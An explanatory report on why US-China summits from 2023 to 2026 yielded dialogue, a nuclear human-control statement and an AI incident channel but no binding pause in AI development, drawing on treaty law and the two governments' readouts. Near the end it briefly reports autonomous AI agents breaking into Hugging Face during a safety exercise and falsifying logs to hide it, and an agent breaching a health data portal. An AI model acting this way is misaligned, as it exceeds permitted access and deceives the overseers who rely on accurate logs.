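# Why US-China leader summits have not produced a binding pause in AI development

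## How leader summits work and what makes their results binding

Chinese President Xi Jinping has met US presidents in person six times since November 2023, twice with Joe Biden and four times with Donald Trump. AI came up at several of these summits. The two governments have agreed to hold talks on AI risks and to set up an incident channel, a direct line for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. They have also made statements about keeping humans in control of AI, but they have not agreed to any limit on its development.

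A pause here means an agreed halt to a defined kind of AI development, for a fixed time or until a stated condition is met. No published text from the summits contains one. The meetings have produced dialogue and political commitments, which are promises between governments that create no legal duty. As far as the public record shows, neither president has asked the other for a pause, so its absence needs a different explanation from a failed negotiation. After the Washington summit of September 2026, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

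Frontier models are the AI models at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Developers train them by feeding a program huge amounts of text, images and other data and adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve. Training uses compute, the processing power that engineers count in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. Training a frontier model usually takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. That makes training an obvious target for a limit, because somebody has to buy, house and power all those chips.

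Companies in the United States and China train nearly all of the most capable AI models, so a limit that left out either country would leave much of the field unrestricted. If only one country stopped, the other could catch up or extend its lead. Both presidents describe their countries as the two leaders in AI, but they draw opposite conclusions from that. Xi said at the White House that the two leading AI nations have "the capability and responsibility" to manage the technology, according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". This is a politician's estimate of his own country's lead, but it helps explain what he thinks the United States would lose by pausing.

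### From talks to text

Ministers and advisers do most of the work of a summit before the leaders meet. They settle what they can over weeks or months and leave a few points for the presidents. For a treaty, formal rules also require preparation. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法* (1990), the law on how China concludes treaties, requires a ministry to draft the Chinese text and the State Council (China's cabinet) to approve it. If negotiators want to make an important change, the draft goes back to the State Council. A binding pause is therefore very unlikely to come out of one afternoon's conversation between leaders. Little of this preparation happens in public, though, so the lack of a visible draft on an AI pause is only limited evidence that no draft exists.

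After the meeting, each government usually publishes its own account, called a readout, which the other side has not necessarily approved. The White House often issues its version as a fact sheet, a list of results with the numbers it wants to advertise. A joint statement is stronger evidence because both governments have to agree on the wording before either can release it.

After the Washington summit, as usual, each government issued its own account. The White House released its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), on the evening of September 25. Beijing did not comment immediately, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, and the Chinese version followed the next day. The two accounts agree on the AI results: a dialogue on risks and benefits, another round in November, and the incident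 channel. However, the White House also said the leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, used "artificial intelligence" throughout. The choice of term matters little, but someone who read only the American account would think both sides had settled on the new one.

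The two governments' accounts of a summit sometimes differ by more than a word. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, compared their accounts of the May 2026 summit. Both used the phrase "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The White House paired it with trade deals and new boards to manage commerce. The Chinese account tied it to respect for China's "core interests" and put Taiwan at the centre, while the American fact sheet left Taiwan out. The accounts of the commercial results also differed. The White House announced at least $17 billion a year in Chinese farm purchases, but China's commerce ministry gave no values or timelines for many of the arrangements and described key outcomes as still pending.

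Sometimes one side offers only a spoken account. China published its readout of the November 2026 Shenzhen meeting first, and the United States had not yet published its own when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent meanwhile told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on keeping humans involved in military decisions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) set his remark beside Xinhua's report, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Xinhua was describing something Xi had urged about AI in general, whereas Bessent described a joint agreement about military decisions. It seems safest to treat a result as agreed only where both governments report it in matching terms, and to treat the rest as one side's claim.

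### What "binding" means in law

The standard definition of a treaty, from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), is "an international agreement concluded between States in written form and governed by international law". A memorandum or a plan can meet this definition, and a grand title doesn't make a document a treaty.

The phrase "governed by international law" causes most of the difficulty because it depends on what the governments intended. Under the US federal regulation *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), the parties must intend their undertaking to be legally binding, which means creating duties under international law. Without that intent, they have made a political commitment, which may carry political or moral weight but does not qualify. The regulation's example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which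 the Cold War powers set out principles on borders and human rights without meaning to create law.

Governments seldom state explicitly whether they intend to be legally bound, so American officials look for signs of that intent. One sign is precise language. A promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system", the regulation's own example, is too vague to count, and such vagueness usually means that nobody wanted to be bound. Form is weaker evidence. The absence of signatures, final clauses and a date of entry into force may suggest a political commitment, but officials can still find an agreement binding if the rest of the text and its context indicate that intent.

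A treaty binds a state in ways that a political commitment does not. Under the Vienna Convention, a state must carry out a treaty in good faith and may not use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. A state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it (given its final, formal consent) must also refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not join. A government that signed an AI pause treaty could therefore hardly rush through the training runs the treaty was meant to stop while its legislature debated ratification.

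International law allows two presidents to bind their countries at a summit. Heads of state need no special papers to conclude a treaty, and a signature is enough if the text gives it that effect. An agreement does not even have to be written. The Vienna Convention does not affect the legal force of unwritten agreements, and *Treaties as Binding International Obligation*, from the American Society of International Law, cites the leading American legal restatement for the view that oral agreements are equally binding, though their terms may be hard to prove. The understanding Bessent described could therefore be binding in principle, but there is no sign that either president intended it to be, and American rules would require officials to put a binding oral agreement into writing.

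China acceded to the convention in 1997, while the United States signed it in 1970 but has not ratified it, according to the *Vienna Convention on the law of treaties* entry in the Dutch government's treaty database. However, the State Department considers many of the convention's provisions to be customary international law, according to a passage quoted in ASIL's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014), so the two governments work from largely the same rules.

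### Who has to approve an agreement

Domestic law decides who must consent before a country is bound. The vocabulary gets confusing here, because the US Constitution uses "treaty" for only one kind of binding agreement, while international law uses it for all of them. An American president has three main routes:

- A treaty in the constitutional sense needs the consent of the Senate by a two-thirds majority, as the Congressional Research Service (2015) sets out. That is 67 votes if every senator takes part, which in practice means support from both parties.
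- A congressional-executive agreement rests on a statute. Congress usually authorises the agreement before negotiations and more rarely approves it afterwards, according to Brookings (2020). The prevailing legal view is that a president may use this route wherever a treaty would be possible, though ASIL's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* notes that some senators have disagreed for certain important agreements.
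- A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own constitutional powers. Lawyers dispute how far those powers go and the courts have said little about it, but presidents use them for weighty matters. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists a security agreement with Ukraine among recent cases.

Other countries regard all three routes as equally binding on the United States, but the choice of route matters more in domestic law. Private companies develop American frontier models, and many provisions of treaties and executive agreements have no enforceable effect in US courts until Congress passes a law to implement them. A president could perhaps commit the country to a pause by signature alone but have no statutory authority to order a company to stop training. A serious pause would therefore probably need Congress to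 act at some stage, whatever form the agreement took.

In China the State Council concludes treaties, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, decides whether to ratify the important ones. The president then ratifies in line with that decision. Under a 1990 law, the agreements that need ratification include treaties of a political nature, agreements that conflict with existing Chinese law, and any agreement whose parties have decided to require it. A pause could fall into any of these categories. Lesser agreements need only the State Council's approval or filing for the record. Under regulations from 2022, officials must also report treaties that affect vital national interests to the Communist Party's Central Committee before concluding them, a step that may matter more in practice than ratification.

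These steps are unlikely to stop an agreement that Xi wants, because he leads both the party and the state. The American process is far less predictable, and a Chinese negotiator has reason to wonder whether the Senate will approve an agreement the president signs, or whether the next president will keep it.

Under the Chinese law, a bilateral treaty is written in Chinese and the other country's language, and both versions carry equal authority. If they seem to differ, the Vienna Convention has rules for reconciling them. But when two readouts differ, as they did over "strategic stability", there is no common text to interpret.

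### How Washington tracks promises that do not bind

US law requires the executive branch to report some political commitments to Congress. Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 out of concern that presidents were using executive agreements to get around the Senate. At first the act covered only binding agreements. Non-binding ones multiplied, and in 2022 Congress amended the act to require the secretary of state to send it the texts of "qualifying non-binding instruments" as well, with an account of the legal authority behind each. An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee asks for it in writing.

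According to the Congressional Research Service, these lists already include a multilateral political understanding on the responsible military use of AI. They also include a memorandum that the United States and Iran signed in Islamabad in June 2026, so a signature alone is weak evidence that a document is legally binding.

Most summit results probably do not require even this light form of reporting. Under the eCFR regulation, the government mostly does not have to send Congress a text that records the general outcomes of a meeting between senior officials, provided it makes the text public within 30 days. A White House fact sheet fits that description well. Instruments that rest on the legal authorities of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies are also exempt. That exemption might cover the memorandum on military crisis communications that the two countries agreed in September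 2026 to sign.

Leaders of congressional committees can request the text of an international arrangement. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked for the text of an arrangement with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States, and the secretary of state later supplied diplomatic notes. If the AI incident channel rests on a written arrangement, a committee leader could ask for that text too. This kind of reporting lets Congress see a promise but does not make it legally binding.

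### Four tests, and the Iran deal as a hard case

People often use "binding" to mean that an agreement will hold. Legal force is only part of that, and an agreement can have it while lacking nearly everything else that would make a pause work. Four questions keep the parts separate:

1. Legal force: do both governments intend to create duties under international law?
2. A specific duty: could an outsider tell from the text whether each side had done what it promised?
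3. A means of checking: can each side find out whether the other is keeping the agreement? (The usual word for this is verification.)
4. A cost for breaking it: what does a government lose if it cheats or walks away?

An agreement can be binding even if its terms are vague or it has no court or arbitrator to rule on disagreements. The economic clauses of the UN Charter (Articles 55 and 56) are binding, but so general that it would be hard to say when a country had broken them. Under the American regulation, governments can intend to be legally bound without providing any way to settle disputes.

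The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, had the opposite mix. Iran reached it with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany, so both Washington and Beijing have first-hand experience of the form. The State Department told Congress that the plan was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, and that nobody had signed it. It consisted of political commitments. (The UN Security Council then endorsed the plan in a resolution whose provisions on UN sanctions did have legal force, so the deal was not wholly outside the law.)

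Its commitments were nonetheless far more exact than those in many treaties. Iran promised to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, both for 15 years. For ten years it would enrich with only about 5,000 of its oldest centrifuges. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency monitored the declared sites, and the plan allowed at most 24 days to resolve a dispute with Iran over access to any other site. If another participant complained of serious violations, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

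In May 2018 Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal and would restore its own sanctions, even though the inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the limits. Iran stayed within them for about another year, then began to exceed them step by step.

Trump could leave the Iran nuclear deal without breaking a treaty or getting anyone's permission, because the deal was a political commitment. But John Kerry, then secretary of state, told a House committee in 2015 that getting treaties through the Senate had become impossible, so demanding one would probably have meant no deal at all. A treaty would not have guaranteed that the United States stayed in, either, since treaties often let a party withdraw on notice. The United States withdrew this way in 2019 from a nuclear missile treaty that the Senate had approved.

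The weaker point of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal seems to have been that the consequences of leaving fell almost entirely on Iran. Iran faced the return of UN sanctions if it cheated. The United States faced criticism from its allies and, in time, an Iranian programme free of the limits, but no automatic penalty. A pause between the United States and China could not use even this lopsided arrangement, because each country can veto any Security Council measure against itself. Unless the two governments built in some other penalty, the main consequence of breaking a pause would be that the other side started training again too.

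## What Biden, Trump and Xi agreed on AI from 2023 to 2025

### Woodside: an agreement to talk

Biden and Xi met on November 15, 2023, in Woodside, south of San Francisco. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) covers AI in one sentence, which states that the leaders agreed the two governments should hold talks to address "the risks of advanced AI systems" and make AI safer. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists "China-U.S. government talks on AI" among several areas in which the presidents agreed to strengthen dialogue.

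At Woodside, both governments put on record that they would hold talks on AI, but only Washington recorded the purpose of the talks. The Chinese text does not mention AI risk or AI safety. Xi grouped AI with climate change as an emerging area where the two countries had common interests. He separately objected to US export controls, which he called a move to contain China's development. Six months later, Chinese officials raised the same complaint in the AI talks.

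At Woodside, the presidents set up a working group on illegal drugs and resumed several named military channels, but they set no date or agenda for the AI talks and named no lead officials. The White House readout ended with a list of working-level consultations that would follow the summit, which ranged from arms control and export control enforcement to agriculture and disability issues but did not include AI.

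Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later told The Times that he believed Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, were sincere in authorising the talks. He thought they felt much less urgency than the Americans did and expected a longer process (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). This is one American official's view of two Chinese leaders, but the agreement's loose terms are consistent with it.

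### Seven hours in Geneva

Officials held the promised talks at a Geneva hotel on May 14, 2024. The Japan Times (2024) reported that about nine people from each side met for seven hours.

Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology and national security at the White House's National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the US delegation. The Commerce Department, which administers the export controls, also sent people. Yang Tao, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led for China, according to Geopolitechs, a website that translated the ministry's account. He brought officials from the ministries of science and industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. China therefore sent agencies that deal with AI at home, but put a diplomat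 who handles relations with Washington in charge.

American officials said publicly before the Geneva meeting that they wanted to exchange views on technical risks and compare how each country defines "risk" and "safety", and that they expected no joint statement, as Han (2024) reported that morning in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*. Washington was also urging China to join a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, according to Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024). Neither report indicates that the Americans went to Geneva to ask for a limit on AI development.

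The two governments published separate accounts the next day. The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024) described a "candid and constructive" exchange on each country's approach to AI safety. Watson wrote that the American side had stressed that AI systems should be safe, secure and trustworthy, and had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", but she gave no examples of that misuse.

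China's account, published in English in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), had the same polite opening as the American one but a different complaint. Chinese officials had stated their "solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression" in AI (other translators chose "pressure" instead of "repression"). They also said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, which would give a voice to many countries left out of a two-sided negotiation. According to Beijing, both sides recognised that AI brings opportunities and risks, and both reaffirmed what the presidents had agreed in San Francisco. Watson's statement includes neither point. The two accounts agree on little more than that officials exchanged views about risk.

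### Why there was no second round

Four people who attended the meeting later gave The Times a worse account of it than either government had. They said a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese officials treated the American worry about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Sullivan said this was because Beijing sees any American proposal to restrict a capability "as being a trap".

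The article *MAD problem* gives a harsher version, from people familiar with the talks, in which the Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety at all until Washington lifted its controls on advanced chips. The milder version seems more likely because both official accounts record an exchange on risk, although diplomats do write such accounts to smooth things over. Both versions come mainly from the American side or from unnamed people, and no Chinese participant has given a comparable account in these reports.

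Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, blames poor preparation. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he called the talks "shambolic" and said the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and of what they could achieve. This fits the record rather well. The Americans came to compare definitions of risk, the Chinese came with a grievance about chips, and nobody appears to have settled beforehand whether chips were on the agenda. Better preparation would have exposed that disagreement earlier but could not have removed it.

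Even so, neither government said the talks were over. Sullivan and Wang Yi met near Beijing in late August 2024, ten weeks before the US presidential election, and agreed to arrange a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time", China Daily reported. That wording committed neither side to a date. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned in May that a new Trump administration might suspend the AI talks.

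Trump won in November, and Biden left office in January 2025 without a second round of talks. Sullivan says he urged the incoming team to continue the dialogue, but found them "far more laissez-faire" about AI and not very interested. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither the Geneva channel nor Center's post at the State Department survived the change of president because generalist diplomats and White House staff had run the channel, rather than bodies with technical expertise and authority over frontier models. Both explanations can be true, since a dialogue with no permanent staff is easy for an uninterested administration to drop.

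The election doesn't explain why the two governments held no second meeting between May and November 2024, when the officials who had met in Geneva were still in place. The most likely reason is that the first meeting had given neither side much reason to hold another. Beijing had won nothing on chips, and Washington had found little Chinese interest in the risks it most wanted to discuss.

### Two resolutions at the United Nations

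The two governments made more progress at the UN in New York than in Geneva. In 2024 each led a General Assembly resolution on AI and co-sponsored the other's. In March the Assembly adopted the American resolution, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. In July it adopted the Chinese one, on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity.

General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, and a government gives up very little by co-sponsoring one. They do show what Washington and Beijing could endorse in public, which was that AI should be safe, that poorer countries should benefit from it, and that governments should cooperate. Both resolutions were written on the assumption that countries would keep developing and spreading AI, and neither called for a halt.

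### Lima: human control over nuclear decisions

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, about two months before Biden left office. This time the two governments' accounts share a sentence almost word for word. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) has the same wording, except with "stressed" in place of "affirmed".

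The nuclear sentence is the only statement on AI safety or military AI that appears in both the American and Chinese texts. In the American text, the leaders also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and stressed that countries should "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese text omits both points and mentions only the need for more international cooperation and for "AI for good for all". The Chinese-language report by Han and Yang for the state news agency Xinhua omits the same points, so translation does not explain the difference.

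Sullivan briefed reporters the same day. The transcript, the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), is the best public explanation of what the Americans thought they had achieved. Sullivan said the two countries had never made this statement before. Asked how urgent the danger was, he said he saw no "imminent risk" of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. His longer-term concern was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could agree on almost nothing in either field, and he said "you need to start somewhere."

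That answer largely explains why the two presidents could accept this sentence and would have found a limit on AI development much harder to accept. Neither country had to change what it was doing. Each country's top leaders decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so the promise required no sacrifice from private companies and no new laws. A leader would also want to keep the promise whatever the other side did, since few leaders want to hand their most important decision to a machine. With a development limit, each side would worry that the other was gaining ground by cheating.

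The nuclear sentence also avoided US technology controls, the subject that had strained the Geneva talks. At Lima, Xi named "China's development right" as one of four red lines and criticised the American policy of "small yard, high fences", which means strict controls on a narrow set of technologies. Beijing could easily see a cap on frontier models as another such control, whereas a sentence about who decides on nuclear use placed no limits on Chinese technology companies.

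Even this promise, which required almost nothing of either government, took at least six months to get. Washington had been pressing China on AI and nuclear weapons since before the Geneva talks in May, and GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) described the Lima statement as the result of months of reported resistance. China had suspended separate nuclear arms control talks with the United States that summer, and one reporter reminded Sullivan that it had refused to sign a text with a similar nuclear line in Seoul only weeks before Lima. Asked what had changed Beijing's mind, Sullivan said only that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside and had it now.

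### What the Lima sentence leaves open

Neither government defined "human control", and neither readout rules out a human decision based on a computer's judgement that nobody had time to check. For example, a computer system could combine radar and satellite data, conclude that missiles are on the way, and recommend a response, which a president with a few minutes to decide then approves.

The words "decision to use" are also narrow, and do not obviously cover early warning, the choice of targets, the communications that carry an order, or the guidance of a weapon after launch. The sentence itself does not mention AI, and only the surrounding paragraph makes the meaning clear. The English version of Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) added "instead of AI", a phrase that is in neither government's readout.

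Later summaries have often described the promise as broader than it was. The Times described an accord to keep AI out of the "command and control" of nuclear weapons, which would also cover warning and communication systems. The American research centre Sandia National Laboratories, in *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), described an agreement to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems. But a military could use AI in its warning systems without breaking the promise the presidents made. Sandia still judged the results of the AI dialogue "modest", with Lima as the most significant advance, and that seems right.

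The Lima statement does poorly on the four tests of an agreement. Nothing suggests that either president meant to create a legal duty. An outsider could recognize a flagrant breach, such as a system that launches weapons by itself, but only after learning that the system existed. The two governments arranged no inspections or exchange of information, and they set no penalty for a breach.

In the same briefing, Sullivan classed the Lima statement as nuclear risk reduction, his term for practices that help avoid mistakes and miscalculation. He distinguished this from arms control, which concerns how many weapons a country has and where it puts them. A pause in AI development would be much closer to arms control, because it would limit what each country could build. Sullivan hoped that officials could carry the Lima statement forward, but he told reporters that he had no assurances from Trump's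 team.

### Busan: a trade truce

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025, during a trade fight. Earlier that month, China had announced broad new export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and Trump had threatened an extra 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods.

Xi raised AI with Trump, saying there was "good potential" for the two countries to work together on it, as well as on illegal immigration, telecoms fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases, according to China Daily's *Xi, Trump chart course for Sino-US ties* (2025). An Associated Press report in Fortune (2025) carried the same list. Xi had also named AI as an area for cooperation at Woodside and Lima, so the offer was not new. Neither report mentions a proposal from him on AI.

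The White House presented the meeting as a trade deal. Its *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) opens with Chinese promises to stop the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl, to "effectively eliminate" the controls on rare earths, to end retaliation against American chipmakers and to open China's market further. TVB News' *White House releases fact sheet with new details on U.S.-China trade deal* (2025) described the rare-earth promise more modestly, as a pause in the controls China had just announced. China would also take steps to let the chipmaker Nexperia resume shipments, and the United States would drop the threatened tariff.

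The truce therefore covered chips as goods to trade, not because of what AI developers might train with them. A summary by the website Docnova lists one American concession on export controls, a one-year suspension of a rule that had extended them to affiliates of blacklisted companies. The companies themselves stayed on the list under that suspension. The reported terms omit everything the Biden-era talks had touched on, including a second round of the AI dialogue, the risks of advanced systems and any follow-up to the nuclear sentence. Later, as the two governments prepared to resume talks, the Asia Society still called Lima their only concrete understanding on AI.

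This is not very surprising, because by October 2025 the Geneva channel was not working and officials had no other dialogue on AI in which to prepare anything for the leaders. The Times reported that the White House took up the idea of an emergency AI channel only in the spring of 2026, after the American company Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed both governments.

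The Busan meeting shows that the two governments can agree to suspend measures for a fixed time. China paused its new rare-earth controls, and Washington suspended its affiliates rule for a year. But officials could lift or restore these government measures by order, and exporters would notice quickly if they came back. Each side also wanted the other to suspend its restrictions, but neither had offered a concession on AI development.

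The table sets the two governments' texts side by side. Geneva was a meeting of officials, and the other three were leader summits.

| Date and place | US text | Chinese text | Legal form | Duty to act | Pause or slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 15, 2023, Woodside | Address the risks of advanced AI and improve safety through government talks | Strengthen dialogue, including "government talks on AI" | Political commitment in separate readouts | Hold talks, with no date set | No mention |
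| May 14, 2024, Geneva | Views exchanged on AI safety; concern about misuse, "including by the PRC" | Views exchanged on risks and governance; objection to US restrictions | No agreement; separate statements | None | No mention |
| November 16, 2024, Lima | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons; address AI risks; prudence in military AI | Same words on nuclear decisions; nothing on AI risks or military AI | Political commitment in separate readouts | Keep the nuclear decision under human control, without a definition | No mention |
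| October 30, 2025, Busan | Trade deal covering fentanyl, rare earths and chipmakers | Xi names AI as an area with potential for cooperation | On AI, a statement by one side only | None reported on AI | None reported for AI |

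## What the three Trump-Xi summits of 2026 said about AI

When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, their governments had not held formal talks on AI for two years. The presidents met again in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and AI came up at all three meetings. The boldest claims about the results come from remarks that Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made to reporters, and the written texts contain much less.

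### Beijing: guardrails in conversation, trade on paper

Trump paid a state visit to Beijing from May 13 to 15. On Air Force One after the talks, he told reporters that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" on AI, according to QOSHE's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails with Xi* (2026). When a reporter asked what kind, he said "guardrails that we talk about all the time", which did little to narrow the subject. In AI policy, guardrails are rules or technical measures that keep AI systems from causing harm while people continue to build and use them. Examples include safety tests before release and bans on certain uses.

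Bessent was more specific. He told CNBC that the two governments would discuss how to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", Semafor reported. Such actors include criminals and terrorists. Two countries that both want to keep building AI can share this aim, because it limits who else can have powerful models without stopping either country from training stronger ones. It could still have required a lot of China, because Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download.

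The main American document, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), dated May 17, doesn't mention AI. It covers Iran, North Korea, rare earths, an order for 200 Boeing aircraft and access to the Chinese market for American beef and poultry. The White House gave the most prominence to two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The Board of Trade deals only with "non-sensitive goods", and Liu, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, read that phrase as leaving AI and advanced chips "outside the room".

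American accounts of what the presidents had agreed on AI varied. Two weeks after the summit, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, said the two sides had agreed to keep discussing whether to set guardrails together (Mitchell, 2026, *Hegseth*). By July the reported agreement was firmer. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), the presidents had agreed in May to launch talks between their governments. The Senate Foreign Relations Democrats welcomed the news of talks on non-state actors, but said they were waiting for the administration to brief them on the scope.

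The presidents probably agreed to hold talks, since several American officials said so and the talks took place in September. It is much less likely that they signed an accord on AI. The White House listed poultry but no such accord, which it would almost certainly have included if one had been signed, and no Chinese government text recording one has come to light. In September both governments announced that they had agreed to establish an AI dialogue, which would have been odd if an accord had already created one in May.

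Commentators in both countries also described the result modestly. Ten days after the visit, Fudan University (2026) said the meeting had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. The Next Web treated Trump's remarks as a "procedural signal" more than a policy announcement.

The Beijing understanding on AI was an unwritten promise to talk, with no published date or agenda, so it meets none of the four tests of an agreement.

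### New York: the talks before the Washington summit

Officials held the promised talks in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, during a round of economic and trade consultations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". The talks covered sharing information about AI risks and early warnings of possible threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

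Bessent said that in these talks the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). This request for a warning system is the clearest case in 2026 of one government asking the other for something on AI.

Economic officials led these talks, unlike the 2024 Geneva meeting, where a White House technology official met a Chinese diplomat. Bessent had already met Vice Premier He Lifeng to work on creating an AI dialogue, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Both men are senior enough to take a result to their presidents, which may be why this round led to something within a week. But neither is an AI specialist. The Asia Society had partly attributed the end of the Geneva channel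 to its dependence on generalists, and the new dialogue could have the same weakness.

### Washington: a dialogue and an incident channel

Xi visited the United States from September 23 to 25. On the afternoon of the last day, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) said that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House released its fact sheet late that night. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the fact sheet announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

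The next day Xinhua published the Chinese list of eight points of agreement. The seventh records the AI dialogue and the incident channel. The White House promised the next round of talks "by November", and the Chinese list gives the date as November. Because the two accounts match so well, the dialogue and the channel are the best documented AI results of any meeting between Trump and Xi.

The two texts still differed over the name. CBS News reported that Trump defended "super intelligence" to reporters by saying, "Artificial means it's fake, and it's not fake." In November he claimed that Xi liked the term too, but Chinese accounts of their Shenzhen meeting still used "artificial intelligence". The disagreement would become serious only if the two governments wrote a limit. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, so a cap on "super intelligence"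 might cover nothing yet built if it followed their usage, or every chatbot if the term meant AI in general.

The two presidents also spoke about AI in very different tones. At the White House on September 24, Xi said the two countries should ensure that the development of AI is "always under human control", according to Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents*. Before the summit, Trump had posted that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", which he said was also China's position. He almost certainly meant that governments should leave AI development alone, not that AI should be frozen at its present level, because he had been resisting calls to slow it down and told reporters after the summit that the country would not be "putting on brakes". Neither government's text confirms his claim about China's position.

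Trump also set a limit on what the two sides could share in the dialogue. "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot," he said, and he was "not looking to open it up". Officials running the dialogue therefore have to discuss the risks of advanced AI without revealing much about how their own country's most advanced systems work. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He reasoned that the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. He still thought that talks could help each side understand the risks and build some confidence.

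### What the incident channel still needs

The channel is less complete than press comparisons to the Cold War "red telephone" suggest. Berkowitz noted that neither government had made clear which incidents would justify using it or what one side would tell the other.

Recent incidents show why both governments might want such a channel. According to VOA, nearly 700 autonomous agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July. The agents ran on OpenAI models in what was supposed to be a safety exercise, and they falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If agents from an American laboratory got into a Chinese hospital or power company in the same way, Chinese officials would have to work out quickly whether it was an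 accident or an attack, and a call from Washington could help if they believed it.

Paul Triolo, who advises companies on technology policy in China, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise, the officials on the line might know less about an incident than the press did. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and assign technical staff to judge what has happened. Triolo thought an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, which would exclude many of the break-ins that Triolo would report.

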